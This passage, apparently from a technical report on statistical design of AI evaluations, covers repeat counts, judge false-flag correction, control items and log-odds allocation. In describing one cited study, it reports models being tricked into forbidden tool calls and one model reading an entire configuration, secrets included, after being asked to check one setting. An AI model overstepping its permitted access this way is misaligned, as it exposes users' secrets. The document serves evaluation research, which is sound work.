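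For the difference, let ρ be the correlation between the two models' failure probabilities across items. Pairing reduces the variance between items to 2V(1 − ρ) but leaves the variance from repeated answers at 2E/K. Replacing V by V(1 − ρ) gives

K = √(E × c_item/(2V(1 − ρ) × c_run))

The best number of repeats for estimating the difference is therefore 1/√(1 − ρ) times the best number for estimating the rates. Suppose an item costs as much as 16 runs and failure probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that E/V is 2. The best K is then 4 for the rates and, if ρ is 0.5, about 5.7 for the difference. A budget worth 3,000 runs would pay for 125 items with four runs per model, or 107 items with six.

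| Correlation between models | Best K for the rates | Best K for the difference | Extra variance in the difference at the rates' best K | Extra variance in the rates at the difference's best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.7 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 7.3 | 9% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 12.6 | 35% | 33% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the conflict hardly matters, because five answers per model would leave both variances within about 1% of their minimum. Zhou and colleagues also found that a moderately wrong K makes little difference. Their five runs per problem would be best for measuring one model if a problem cost as much as about 88 runs. If a problem cost ten times that, using five runs would make the interval 1.3% wider than using the best number. If it cost a tenth as much, the interval would be 9% wider.

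The conflict is larger for two versions of the same model, since the same items tend to be hard for both. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Variation between tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error of the difference as randomness in the answers did. The ratio of the variances is 1 to 36, so if a task cost as much as 16 runs, the best K would be about 17. When Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference rose from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

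An evaluator can find the right K from a pilot with at least two runs per item. If p̂_i is the measured failure rate on item i, the formulas used by Zhou and colleagues are

E ≈ the average of p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) × K/(K − 1)

V ≈ the variance of p̂_i across items − E/K

For the difference, the evaluator calculates the variance across items of A's rate minus B's, then subtracts (E_A + E_B)/K. Without the subtraction, random variation between answers would be counted as real variation between items, and the evaluator would run too few repeats.

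This correction for random variation between calls can reverse a comparison between models. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured how much AI judges' verdicts depend on the wording of their instructions. With four calls per wording, a Qwen model seemed more sensitive than a Gemma model, scoring 0.025 to Gemma's 0.019. After the correction, Qwen scored 0.005 and Gemma 0.018.

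### More templates, wordings and judges

An evaluator can add templates, wordings of the same question, judges or scaffolds, as well as items and repeats. Variation that affects two models equally cancels out of the difference between their failure rates but not out of the rates themselves, so estimating absolute rates requires a wider range of test conditions than comparing the models does.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much a single score benefits from more templates. It tested a small model specialised in maths on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths questions into templates with changeable names and numbers. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Differences between templates accounted for about three-quarters of the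 variance in success between problems, so further problems from the same template added little. With a fixed set of templates, going from five problems per template to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

Sampling from only a few groups loses less precision when the groups are similar. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, and differences between projects typically explained only 3.4% of the variance in results. Estimates from 40 tasks in two projects had a standard deviation of 9.0 points, versus 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random, so they were about as precise as estimates from 26 random tasks. Results from three earlier systems were enough to predict this loss of precision well for a typical new system.

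Qiu measured the loss from using fewer templates for single scores. The loss could be smaller for the difference between two models' scores, unless only one model struggles with certain templates. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, only one model struggled with certain subjects. An evaluator who mainly wants to estimate a difference can therefore use fewer templates only after checking that the models fail on similar ones.

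*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compares ways of allocating a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between items made up about 80% of the variance of the average score, and differences in wording made up less than 3%. Asking each question three times in the same words gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added new items until all 200 had been used, then used the remaining calls for other wordings. With larger numbers of calls, that plan had about half the error of a design that stopped after running each item once.

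The small share of variance due to wording depended on which wordings the test included. Messing left out one that did not ask the model to reply with a letter, because many of the answers were cut off. Including it and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

A low temperature can also hide the effect of wording. When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature of a Qwen judge from 1 to 0, repeated calls almost always agreed, but the estimated effect of wording rose nearly fivefold. An evaluator who looked only at the repeated calls might wrongly conclude that one wording was enough.

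Messing analyzed 141 answers from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with each answer graded by three AI judges. Differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance of the average safety score, while repeated calls accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Spending 120 times as much as the basic design cut it by only another 5%.

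This is strong evidence for using several judges to measure an absolute rate. It is weaker evidence for using them to measure a difference between models, because a judge that is equally strict with both models shifts both rates by the same amount. Messing's statistical model has no term for judges that favour particular models, so the results don't show how much judge error would remain in a difference.

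Scaffolds can directly affect the difference between two models' scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, Messing estimated that changing the scaffold shifted individual models' scores, relative to other models, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. This gives the difference between two models under a single scaffold a standard deviation of about 5 points. More tasks or repeats would not reduce this variation, so for agents both aims require more scaffolds.

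No fixed rule covers all these cases, but planning the allocation can save many trials. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) developed a method for dividing a fixed number of outputs between new tasks and repeated runs. They tested it on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, using 16 model configurations with 1,100 outputs each. For 15 of the 16 configurations, the intervals were narrower on average than with uniform random sampling, and the median reduction in width was 31%.

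### Weighting the two aims

An evaluator who needs both results can minimise a weighted sum of the variances:

(1 − w) × (Var(A) + Var(B)) + w × Var(A − B)

where w runs from 0, if only the rates matter, to 1, if only the difference does. For repeats, this replaces V(1 − ρ) in the earlier formula by V(1 − wρ):

K = √(E × c_item/(2V(1 − wρ) × c_run))

With the same costs as before, a correlation of 0.5 and w = ½, K is about 4.6.

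To choose prompts, the evaluator takes the same weighted sum of the g(x) values and samples in proportion to P(x) times the square root of that sum. In the three-group example, a weight of 0.9 on the difference gives standard errors of 0.27 points for A's rate, 0.18 for B's and 0.20 for the difference. The design for the difference alone gave 0.53, 0.50 and 0.19. A small weight on the rates therefore restores most of the precision they had lost, with almost no increase in the standard error of the difference.

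Brain imaging has a similar problem. In *Optimal design for event-related functional magnetic resonance imaging*, Kao, Mandal and Stufken (2008) planned experiments in which a person in a scanner is given brief stimuli mixed with periods of rest. Researchers may want to know how strongly each type of stimulus activates a brain region (its individual effect) and how the types differ (the pairwise contrasts). Kao and colleagues varied the weight on these two aims and used a search algorithm to find the best sequence of stimuli and rest for each weight.

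They measured each sequence by its efficiency, which compares its precision for one aim with that of the best sequence found for that aim. An efficiency of 50% means roughly twice the variance. For detecting activation with two types of stimulus, the results were:

| Weight on individual effects | Efficiency for individual effects | Efficiency for contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 59% |
| 1/2 | 97% | 67% |
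| 1/8 | 78% | 80% |
| 1/16 | 65% | 85% |
| 0 | 5% | 100% |

Sequences designed only for contrasts were almost useless for estimating individual effects, because they contained hardly any rest periods to serve as a baseline. Sequences designed only for individual effects were still reasonably efficient for contrasts. Giving individual effects a weight of only 1/16 raised the efficiency of estimating them from 5% to 65%.

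A test of AI models measures each failure rate directly, so it needs no rest periods, and comparing two models on randomly chosen items doesn't cause this kind of loss. The closest equivalent is grading only the items on which the two models disagree, because that leaves out items needed to measure their absolute failure rates.

Equal weights did not give equal efficiency in the brain-imaging designs. The weight on individual effects that balanced the two aims was about 1/8 with two types of stimulus, 1/4 with three and 1/3 with four. Kao and colleagues had to calculate the efficiencies for each weight to find this. An evaluator of AI models should calculate the standard errors for several values of w before choosing one. If a safety rule already fixes how precise the absolute rates must be, the evaluator can pick the largest w that meets that requirement.

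## Whether null and control items are worth their trials

Rest periods took up scanning time in Kao and colleagues' brain-imaging designs, but without them researchers could barely estimate individual effects. Evaluators of AI models can similarly set aside trials for *control items*, whose correct grades they know in advance, to measure the test instead of the model. A *null item* is a control item on which the failure under test cannot occur, so any failure flagged on it is a false positive. In a test for leaks of private data, a question put to a model that has no private data would be a null item. Each trial on a null item leaves one fewer for real items, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate.

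### Null events in brain imaging

*Stochastic Designs in Event-Related fMRI* (Friston, Zarahn and Josephs, 1999) points out that a design that is ideal for measuring one effect may be less suitable for another. Researchers can add *null events*, moments when a stimulus could have appeared but does not, to a rapid sequence of stimuli. This creates rest periods that serve as a baseline for measuring individual responses. Null events aren't needed to estimate the difference between two responses.

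Henson (2005), in *Design efficiency in FMRI*, explains why. The signal in a brain scan peaks four to six seconds after a stimulus and can take up to 30 seconds to settle. If stimuli of types A and B arrive in random order every few seconds, their signals overlap, and A's tends to be high when B's is low. The total therefore hardly varies, which makes it difficult to distinguish from the background, while the difference varies a great deal. If a third of the events are null, the total varies too. The estimate of the difference becomes slightly less precise, since A and B now fill only two-thirds of the slots. (All this assumes that overlapping responses simply add up, which is only roughly true at short intervals.)

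Henson still doubts that null events are usually worth including. One reason is that the baseline may be meaningless. A dark screen is a clear baseline for the part of the brain that first processes flashes of light, but it is often unclear what regions involved in thinking are doing between stimuli. If fewer than about a third of the slots are empty, people also come to expect a stimulus in each one and react with surprise when none appears, so the null event becomes an event itself. Unpredictable timing can also make them respond late or miss a stimulus. Henson often prefers a simple control stimulus. Some kind of baseline is still useful, because when a researcher finds no difference between two types of picture, it shows whether the brain responded to either.

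Little of this carries over directly to AI failure rates, which an evaluator can measure without a baseline. A model also usually sees each item without the earlier ones, so its answers don't overlap and it can't react to a null item being rare. Null items become useful when the judge flags good answers, or when something in the test setup causes flags unrelated to the failure under test.

Some failures need a baseline. If a user states a political opinion and the model agrees, the model might have given the same answer anyway. To find out how often the user's opinion changes the answer, the evaluator also has to ask the same question without the opinion.

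### How false flags affect rates and differences

The running example has so far assumed a judge that makes no mistakes. Now let s be the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of true failures that it flags, and let f be its *false-flag rate*, the share of non-failures that it flags. If the model truly fails in a share p of trials, the judge correctly flags sp of all trials and wrongly flags f(1 − p). The flagged rate r is therefore

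r = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

and solving for the true rate gives

p = (r − f)/(s − f)

If s and f are the same for both models, the added f cancels when the evaluator subtracts one flagged rate from the other:

r_A − r_B = (s − f)(p_A − p_B)

The judge's mistakes multiply the difference between the models' failure rates by s − f, which is close to 1 for a good judge. They multiply each model's rate by the same factor, but then add f to it. The table shows the true rates that would produce flagged rates of 4% and 2% if the judge caught every failure.

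| False-flag rate | A's true rate | B's true rate | Difference | A's rate divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.00 points | 2 |
| 0.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 2.01 points | 2.3 |
| 1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.02 points | 3 |
| 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 2.03 points | 5 |
| 2% | 2.0% | 0% | 2.04 points | undefined |

The difference barely changes, while B's true rate could be anywhere from zero to 2%. The interval around A's flagged rate, 3.1% to 5.1%, seemed to put A above the 3% release limit, but with a false-flag rate of 1%, A's true rate would be almost exactly 3%.

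Missed failures shrink the measured difference too. If the judge catches only 80% of failures and f is 1%, the true rates are 3.8% and 1.3%, and the true difference is 2.5 points, not the measured 2. Null items can't reveal this problem because they contain no failures to miss, so the evaluator would need answers known to be failures. Known failures also provide Henson's kind of safety net. If the judge flags nothing in a whole test, a few of them will show whether it can flag anything.

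The measured difference between the models is biased if the judge wrongly flags their good answers at different rates. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of A's good answers and none of B's. Both models would then have a true failure rate of about 2%, and the whole measured difference would come from the judge's errors. An evaluator who wants only the difference therefore needs null items for each model, unless there is good reason to think that the false-flag rates are equal.

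### How many trials to give to controls

Once the evaluator has chosen a contrast, the square-root rule gives the best share of trials for controls. If every trial has the same variance, the number of trials in each group should be proportional to the absolute value of its weight in the contrast. For the difference between models A and B, the weights are +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for the controls, so the controls get no trials. For the average of the two models measured against a baseline, the weights are +½ for each model and −1 for the controls, so the controls get half of all trials. They still get half with more models, because the models' weights always add up to 1.

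An evaluator may instead want to compare each of k models with one shared control group. With n trials per model, n₀ controls and a variance of σ² per trial, the variances of the k comparisons add up to

k × σ²/n + k × σ²/n₀

The first term is a sum over k separate groups, each with a constant of σ². The control group has a constant of kσ² because its error enters every comparison, so by the square-root rule n₀ is √k times n. With two models and 3,000 trials, each model gets about 879 trials and the controls get about 1,243. Each model then has 621 fewer trials than it would without controls, which raises the standard error of the difference between the models by 31%, from 0.62 to 0.81 points.

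Sharing one control group makes sense only if its flagged rate applies to both models. If each model needs its own controls, the contrast becomes A's excess over A's controls minus B's excess over B's controls. The four groups have weights of equal size, so each gets 750 trials, and the standard error is twice what it would be without controls.

These shares are too high for most failure tests, because flags on null items are usually rarer than flags on real items and so vary less. The next table uses the actual variances for a judge with a false-flag rate of 1% and perfect sensitivity. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points, and includes both bias and sampling error.

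| Null items | Trials per model | Typical error, A's rate | Typical error, B's rate | Standard error, difference in flagged rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no correction | 1,500 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| 300 | 1,350 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 1,243 | 879 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

Using a tenth of the budget for null items brings most of the benefit for A and makes the comparison only slightly less precise, but B's rate remains very uncertain. The evaluator would expect three false flags in 300 null items. The Wilson interval for that result is 0.3% to 2.9%, so false flags could account for all of B's flagged rate. Even with 1,243 null items, an approximate 95% interval for B's true rate just includes zero.

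When false flags are very rare, correcting for them can increase the error. If f is 0.2%, ignoring it gives a typical error of 0.54 points for A's rate. Using 1,243 trials on null items to correct for it raises the error to 0.67 points, because having fewer real trials adds more error than correcting the small bias removes. But the evaluator doesn't know f in advance, and showing that it is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 null items with no flags.

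One advantage of null items over real ones is that nobody has to grade them. Where human labels are the main expense and runs are cheap, a large set of null items may cost very little.

### Correcting for the judge's errors with labelled answers

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate both kinds of error from a *calibration set*, a collection of answers that people have labelled and the judge has also graded. The share of known failures that the judge flags gives an estimate of s, and the share of known passes that it flags gives an estimate of f. Putting these into p = (r − f)/(s − f) gives the corrected rate. The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen derived it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. (Lee and colleagues estimate the pass rate, so their "sensitivity" is 1 − f here, and their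 "specificity" is s.)

With n test answers, m_fail known failures and m_pass known passes, the variance of the corrected failure rate is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + p²s(1 − s)/m_fail + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m_pass]/(s − f)²

The three terms in the square brackets come from the choice of test items, the uncertainty about s and the uncertainty about f. Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first. Dividing by (s − f)² makes all three larger when the judge is poor.

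To get an interval that works with small counts, Lee and colleagues add about two flagged and two unflagged answers to the test results. They also add one flagged and one unflagged answer to the known failures, and the same to the known passes. They then recalculate every quantity and centre the 95% interval on

p + 2 × 1.96² × (ps(1 − s)/m_fail − (1 − p)f(1 − f)/m_pass)

It extends 1.96 standard errors either side of that point.

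Suppose people have labelled 200 answers, and the judge flags 10 of the 11 failures and 2 of the 189 passes. Correcting for these error rates changes Model A's flagged rate of 4% to an estimated true rate of about 3.3%, and widens the interval from 3.1%–5.1% to 0.7%–5.7%. About two-thirds of the corrected estimate's variance comes from uncertainty about the false-flag rate, even though nearly all the labels went towards estimating it.

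That division of labels follows a rule in the paper. The last two terms of the variance have the familiar form of a constant divided by a number of trials, so the square-root rule applies. For a judge that is nearly always right, it gives

m_pass/m_fail ≈ ((1 − r)/r) × √(f/(1 − s))

If the judge passes 97% of answers and wrongly flags passes at the same rate as it misses failures, the ratio is 0.97/0.03, or about 32 known passes for every known failure. False flags matter more when failures are rare because the judge has more chances to make them. The ratio is lower if the judge misses failures at a higher rate than it wrongly flags passes. For example, it is about 10 to 1 if the judge misses 10% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of passes.

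The rule uses the flagged rate r in place of the true rate p, which is inaccurate when false flags make up much of r. If both error rates are 1% and the flagged rate is 3%, the true rate is 2.04%, and the best ratio is 48 to 1 instead of 32 to 1.

Since s and f are unknown, Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of, for example, ten known failures and ten known passes. If f is 1%, ten passes will usually contain no false flag, so they add one flagged and one unflagged answer to each group, much like the offsets that protect Neyman allocation. In the example above, if the judge caught nine of the ten failures in the pilot and wrongly flagged none of the passes, the split would be 11 and 189. If the judge's true error rates match those in the example, this split gives a standard error about 17% smaller than 100 of each would.

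This design needs few known failures, but they may be the hardest items to collect. If 3.3% of answers are failures, people would have to label about 330 random answers to find 11. Taking them from answers the judge has flagged would be much quicker, but it would leave out every failure the judge missed and make its sensitivity look perfect. Evaluators could write failures by hand or reuse confirmed ones from earlier tests, as long as the judge detects them about as often as new ones. Known passes are easier to collect, because null items supply them without human labels.

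### When human labels alone are better

People who can label a calibration set could label test answers instead and estimate the failure rate without a judge. Lee and colleagues compare the two uses of the same number of labels, assuming that the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers and that the calibration set is a random sample. If the judge is right with probability q on both passes and failures, using it gives a lower variance only when the failure rate lies between

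½ − √(½ − 1/(4(2q − 1)²)) and ½ + √(½ − 1/(4(2q − 1)²))

The failure rate must be at least 6.3% with a judge that is right 95% of the time, and at least 1.04% with one that is right 99% of the time. For rare failures, the judge's error rate therefore has to be slightly lower than the failure rate it helps measure. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the judge would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time.

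Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, using comparisons that involved one particular model. None of the judges was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between answers, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so. On Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction's 95% intervals still contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits of the data, depending on the model.

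Correcting every model's rate can make a comparison worse. The next table shows how often the estimated win rates put six models in exactly the right order.

| Judge | Share of data used for calibration | Right order, uncorrected | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

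If the evaluator used the same s and f for every model, the correction couldn't change the models' ranking, since (r − f)/(s − f) always rises with r. Separate corrections remove bias that differs between models, but each adds its own sampling error. GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, so with few labels the added error outweighed the reduction in bias.

The method works even when the calibration set and the test set contain different shares of failures. A simpler method, the basis of *prediction-powered inference*, adds the average difference between human labels and the judge's grades in the calibration set to the flagged rate. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of passes, and half the calibration set consists of failures. On that set, the judge's flagged rate is 4.5 points too low. Adding 4.5 points to A's flagged rate of 4% gives 8.5%, while the formula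 with s and f gives the right answer, 3.4%. Weighting the calibration labels to match the test population would fix the simpler method.

### Control results in two tests of AI models

Two tests from 2026 show that false flags can differ between models and that items intended as nulls may not be null. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools for work in fields such as finance, law and medicine, and tried to trick them into making forbidden tool calls, which a rule-based program flagged. Twelve control scenarios asked only for permitted information and took up 22% of the planned runs.

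The program flagged 147 of 3,887 control runs, or 3.8%. It flagged none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 648 runs, 29 of GLM-4.7's 647 (4.5%) and 92 of DeepSeek V3.2's 648 (14.2%). The rate also depended on the instructions, and was 1.8% when they were neutral, 1.9% when they stressed safety and 7.7% when they encouraged the models to use tools. A single false-flag rate for all models and instructions would therefore have been wrong.

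These false flags hardly affected the main results, because the failure rates were so high. With neutral instructions, DeepSeek avoided forbidden calls in only 21% of the runs that tried to trick it. Cartagena and Teixeira add the whole false-flag rate of 14.2% to get a corrected figure of at most 35%. But only non-failures can produce false flags, so if the program catches every failure, the corrected figure is 0.21/(1 − 0.142), or about 24%. The same false flags would ruin the estimates in the running example, where failures are much rarer, because even GLM's false-flag rate of 4.5% would be more than enough to explain all of A's flags.

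These rates are more uncertain than they would be with 648 independent runs per model, because each model's 648 control runs came from only 12 scenarios, repeated with different wordings, instructions and monitoring settings. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on Claude's false-flag rate would be below 0.5% by the rule of three. If each scenario either always or never produces false flags, there are effectively only 12 trials, and the upper bound is 22%.

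Whether these flags were false is also debatable. In one control scenario, the user asked DeepSeek to check a single logging setting. It found the setting, then made a second call that read the entire configuration, including secrets. The program correctly detected that this call exposed secrets. An evaluator should count this as a false flag when measuring how often models give in to tricks, but as a failure when measuring how often they read secrets without permission. In the second case, subtracting it from the failure rate would hide a real problem.

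*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used controls to look for faults in the test setup. The study gave six models safety questions both directly and through three scaffolds. One scaffold, map-reduce, had the model split each question into parts, answer them in separate calls and combine the results. Across four benchmarks, the share of safe answers fell by 7.3 percentage points with this scaffold. To see whether it also harmed performance on questions with no safety content, Gringras ran 500 factual questions about AI in all 24 combinations of model and setup, producing 12,000 records.

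No scaffold significantly reduced accuracy on these questions. With map-reduce, the average fell by only 0.8 points, but 30.9% of the individual results changed. About 16% went from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right, so the scaffold had a large effect that nearly cancelled out in the average. An evaluator who uses controls should compare them item by item, as in a paired comparison between models.

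Gringras had also planned to use TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a null control, because scaffolds seemed unlikely to affect factual questions. Accuracy on it fell by 19.3 points with map-reduce, the largest average loss on any benchmark. Missing answer options probably caused part of the loss, since the questions were multiple-choice but the separate calls usually didn't receive the options.

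Gringras tested this explanation directly by restoring the options on 200 questions. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for a fifth. The experiment was more informative than the factual control, which could show only that the scaffold did not lower every kind of score. As Gringras notes, a fault in the setup can affect some tasks but not others, so an unchanged score on the control does not rule out a fault.

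Controls that closely resemble the real items can reveal more. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions, where the unbiased answer is that the passage doesn't say, and similar questions that the passage does answer, which serve as controls. A scaffold in which a second call criticised the first answer raised accuracy on the ambiguous questions from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it on the answerable ones from 84.9% to 67.9%. An evaluator who used only the ambiguous questions could have concluded that the scaffold reduced bias and missed the drop in accuracy on the others.

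A control group can also be too small to be useful. In a separate experiment, Gringras compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same questions. The format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on the safety benchmarks and by −1 point on the factual control. But the control had ten questions and a 95% interval from −16 to +15 points, so it could not rule out an effect as large as the 4.8 points on BBQ or the 5.7 points on TruthfulQA.

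### Whether false flags on controls match those on real items

Every correction in this section assumes that the judge wrongly flags the same share of good answers on controls as on real items. *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (Zhou, 2026) gives a counterexample with human raters. One rater saw irony in 13% of formal texts and in 58% of texts rewritten in a casual social-media style, although neither kind was meant to be ironic. The same rater recognised 93.3% of the texts that were meant to be ironic.

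Suppose an evaluator used the formal texts as null items to correct the rate for the social-media texts. The corrected share of ironic texts would be (0.58 − 0.13)/(0.933 − 0.13), or 56%, when the intended share was zero. The correction would remove almost none of the error, yet the result would look more trustworthy than the raw figure. The 58% came from one rater, and the second saw irony in 26% of the social-media texts. Zhou concluded that the casual style could not serve as an irony-free control.

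Controls can also overstate the false-flag rate on real items. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that theirs do, because the controls are requests for permitted data that is close to the forbidden kind, while the real items are requests for clearly forbidden data. This is plausible, but the control runs alone can't confirm it. Easy controls tend to make f look too low, and borderline ones tend to make it look too high. If the evaluator can't match the controls to the real items, using both kinds would at least give a range.

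Lee and colleagues' method relies on the same assumption. The calibration set can contain a different share of failures than the test set, but its failures and passes can't be easier to judge. They suggest grouping answers by features that may affect the judge, such as length, and correcting each group separately. That requires enough known failures and passes in every group, which takes a lot of labeling when failures are rare.

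When failures are rare, having people check the flagged answers is often a better way to deal with false flags. This would take 90 labels in the running example, where the judge flags 60 answers from A and 30 from B. If the false-flag rate is 1% and the judge misses nothing, people would confirm about 45 of A's flags and 15 of B's. The standard errors would be 0.44 and 0.26 percentage points, smaller than with any number of null items in the earlier table. All 3,000 trials would still be on real items, and the result would not depend on whether controls resemble the real items.

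Null items are more useful when people can't do this. There may be thousands of flags, for example, or a single answer may not show whether the failure occurred, as with the model that agrees with a user's political opinion. Null items also help when the setup is at fault, because a person who reads a wrong answer may be unable to tell that the scaffold had removed the options.

Checking flagged answers doesn't reveal failures that the judge missed. If people also labelled 300 of A's 1,440 unflagged answers and found no failures, the judge could still have missed as many as 12 among the 1,440, which would add 0.8 points to A's failure rate. Reducing this uncertainty takes many more labels or a good supply of known failures, so an evaluator with limited human labels may do better to use them on missed failures and rely on the 90 checks for false flags.

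## Whether results for linear models hold for pass/fail outputs

Statisticians worked out much of the theory of allocation for *linear models*, in which each measurement is a weighted sum of unknown quantities plus random noise with the same variance for every measurement. The control shares of 41% and 50% in the last section assume this equal variance. Pass/fail grades don't meet this assumption, because their variance, p(1 − p), depends on the failure rate. Results about average failure rates need only a small correction for this, but results about log-odds, the scale that most statistical models of pass/fail data use, can reverse.

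### Why a linear model has one best design

An experimenter can write the plan of an experiment as a table X, with one row for each measurement and one column for each unknown quantity. In a linear model, as Henson explains, the variance of an estimated contrast is

σ² × c′(X′X)⁻¹c

where σ² is the variance of the noise, c lists the contrast weights, and X′X is the *information matrix*. X′X contains the plan and none of the unknown quantities. If X has one column for model A and one for model B, X′X holds just the two numbers of trials, and the variance of the difference is σ²(1/n_A + 1/n_B). An equal split minimises this whatever the two averages turn out to be, so the experimenter can find the best design before taking any measurements.

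The usual model for pass/fail results is the *logistic model*, in which the unknown quantities add up to the log-odds of failure, ln(p/(1 − p)). A failure rate p of 50% has log-odds of 0, 4% has −3.18 and 2% has −3.89. Log-odds can take any value, so the failure rate stays between 0% and 100% whatever the unknown quantities add up to.

Yang, Chen and Yang (2026), in *A-optimal Designs under Generalized Linear Models*, study a family of models that includes both kinds. In this family, each trial has a weight

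ν = (dμ/dη)²/Var(Y)

where Y is the result, μ is its average, and η is that average on the model's scale. The numerator measures how strongly the average responds to a change in η, and the denominator measures how noisy the result is. In a logistic model, μ is p, η is the log-odds and dμ/dη is p(1 − p), so the weight is also p(1 − p). The information matrix becomes X′WX, where W contains these weights, and the unknown failure rates are now part of the calculation. To find the best way of measuring how often the models fail, the evaluator already has to know roughly how often they fail.

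### Contrasts of average failure rates

An evaluator who wants only failure rates and the differences between them doesn't need log-odds. For independent trials, the variance of a contrast of averages is

Σ c_j²σ_j²/n_j

whatever the distribution of the results, because the derivation uses only the fact that variances of independent results add. The formula holds for counts of defects and scores out of ten as well as for pass/fail grades, where σ_j² is p_j(1 − p_j). The square-root rule and Neyman allocation follow from it, so they carry over too.

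The equal variances do not. In the last section's example of two models that share one control group, suppose the judge flags 4% of A's answers, 2% of B's and 1% of the controls. The variances of the two comparisons then add up to

0.0384/n_A + 0.0196/n_B + 2 × 0.0099/n₀

The square roots of the three constants are 0.196, 0.140 and 0.141, and the best allocation is in proportion to them.

| Assumption | Model A | Model B | Controls | Controls' share |
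|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variances | 879 | 879 | 1,243 | 41% |
| Flagged rates of 4% and 2%, false-flag rate of 1% | 1,233 | 881 | 886 | 30% |
| Flagged rates of 4% and 2%, false-flag rate of 0.2% | 1,473 | 1,052 | 475 | 16% |

If the false-flag rate is 1%, the equal-variance split has about 8% more total variance than the best split, and the standard error of the difference between A and B is 0.81 points instead of 0.73. The other contrast in the last section compares the average of the two models with the controls. For that contrast, the controls' share falls from 50% to 37%.

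### The best split on the log-odds scale

For the difference between two failure rates, the square-root rule uses the constants 0.0384 and 0.0196, and gives about 1,750 trials to A and 1,250 to B. The constants are different for a difference in log-odds. The slope of ln(p/(1 − p)) is 1/(p(1 − p)), so a small error in the measured rate produces an error 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the log-odds. The variance of the estimated log-odds is therefore approximately

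[1/(p(1 − p))]² × p(1 − p)/n = 1/(n × p(1 − p))

The constants are now 1/0.0384 = 26.0 and 1/0.0196 = 51.0, and their square roots are 5.10 and 7.14. The best split gives about 1,250 trials to A and 1,750 to B, the reverse of the split for rates.

This is because the standard error of the log-odds of a rare failure is close to 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures. With 1,500 trials each, A fails about 60 times and B about 30, so B's log-odds are less certain than A's, even though B's failure rate has the smaller standard error. The same problem arises when an evaluator wants to report that A fails "twice as often" as B. The best split for estimating that ratio is about 1,235 trials for A and 1,765 for B.

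| Trials for A and B | Standard error, difference in rates | Standard error, difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,750 and 1,250 | 0.613 points | 0.236 |
| 1,500 and 1,500 | 0.622 points | 0.227 |
| 1,250 and 1,750 | 0.647 points | 0.224 |

Choosing the split for the wrong scale means running 11% more trials to match the precision of the best split, while an equal split needs only 3% more on either scale. An equal split is also best under *D-optimality*, which for two separate models means minimizing the product of the two variances. The split affects that product only through n_A × n_B, which is largest when the two numbers of trials are equal, regardless of the failure rates or the scale.

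Yang and colleagues use *A-optimality*, which minimises the average variance of the model's parameter estimates. The best split depends on how the parameters are defined. If they are the log-odds of A and of B, it is 1,250 to 1,750. If they are A's log-odds and the difference between B and A, as is common in statistical software, A's variance counts twice and the best split becomes 1,508 to 1,492. Yang and colleagues recommend a weighted version when some parameters matter more than others. An evaluator should therefore specify the contrast of interest before using a program to find an optimal design.

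### Equal shifts in log-odds and unequal shifts in rates

The difference between A and B is 0.71 on the log-odds scale. The same shift has very different effects on other failure rates:

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| 20% | 34% | 14 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |

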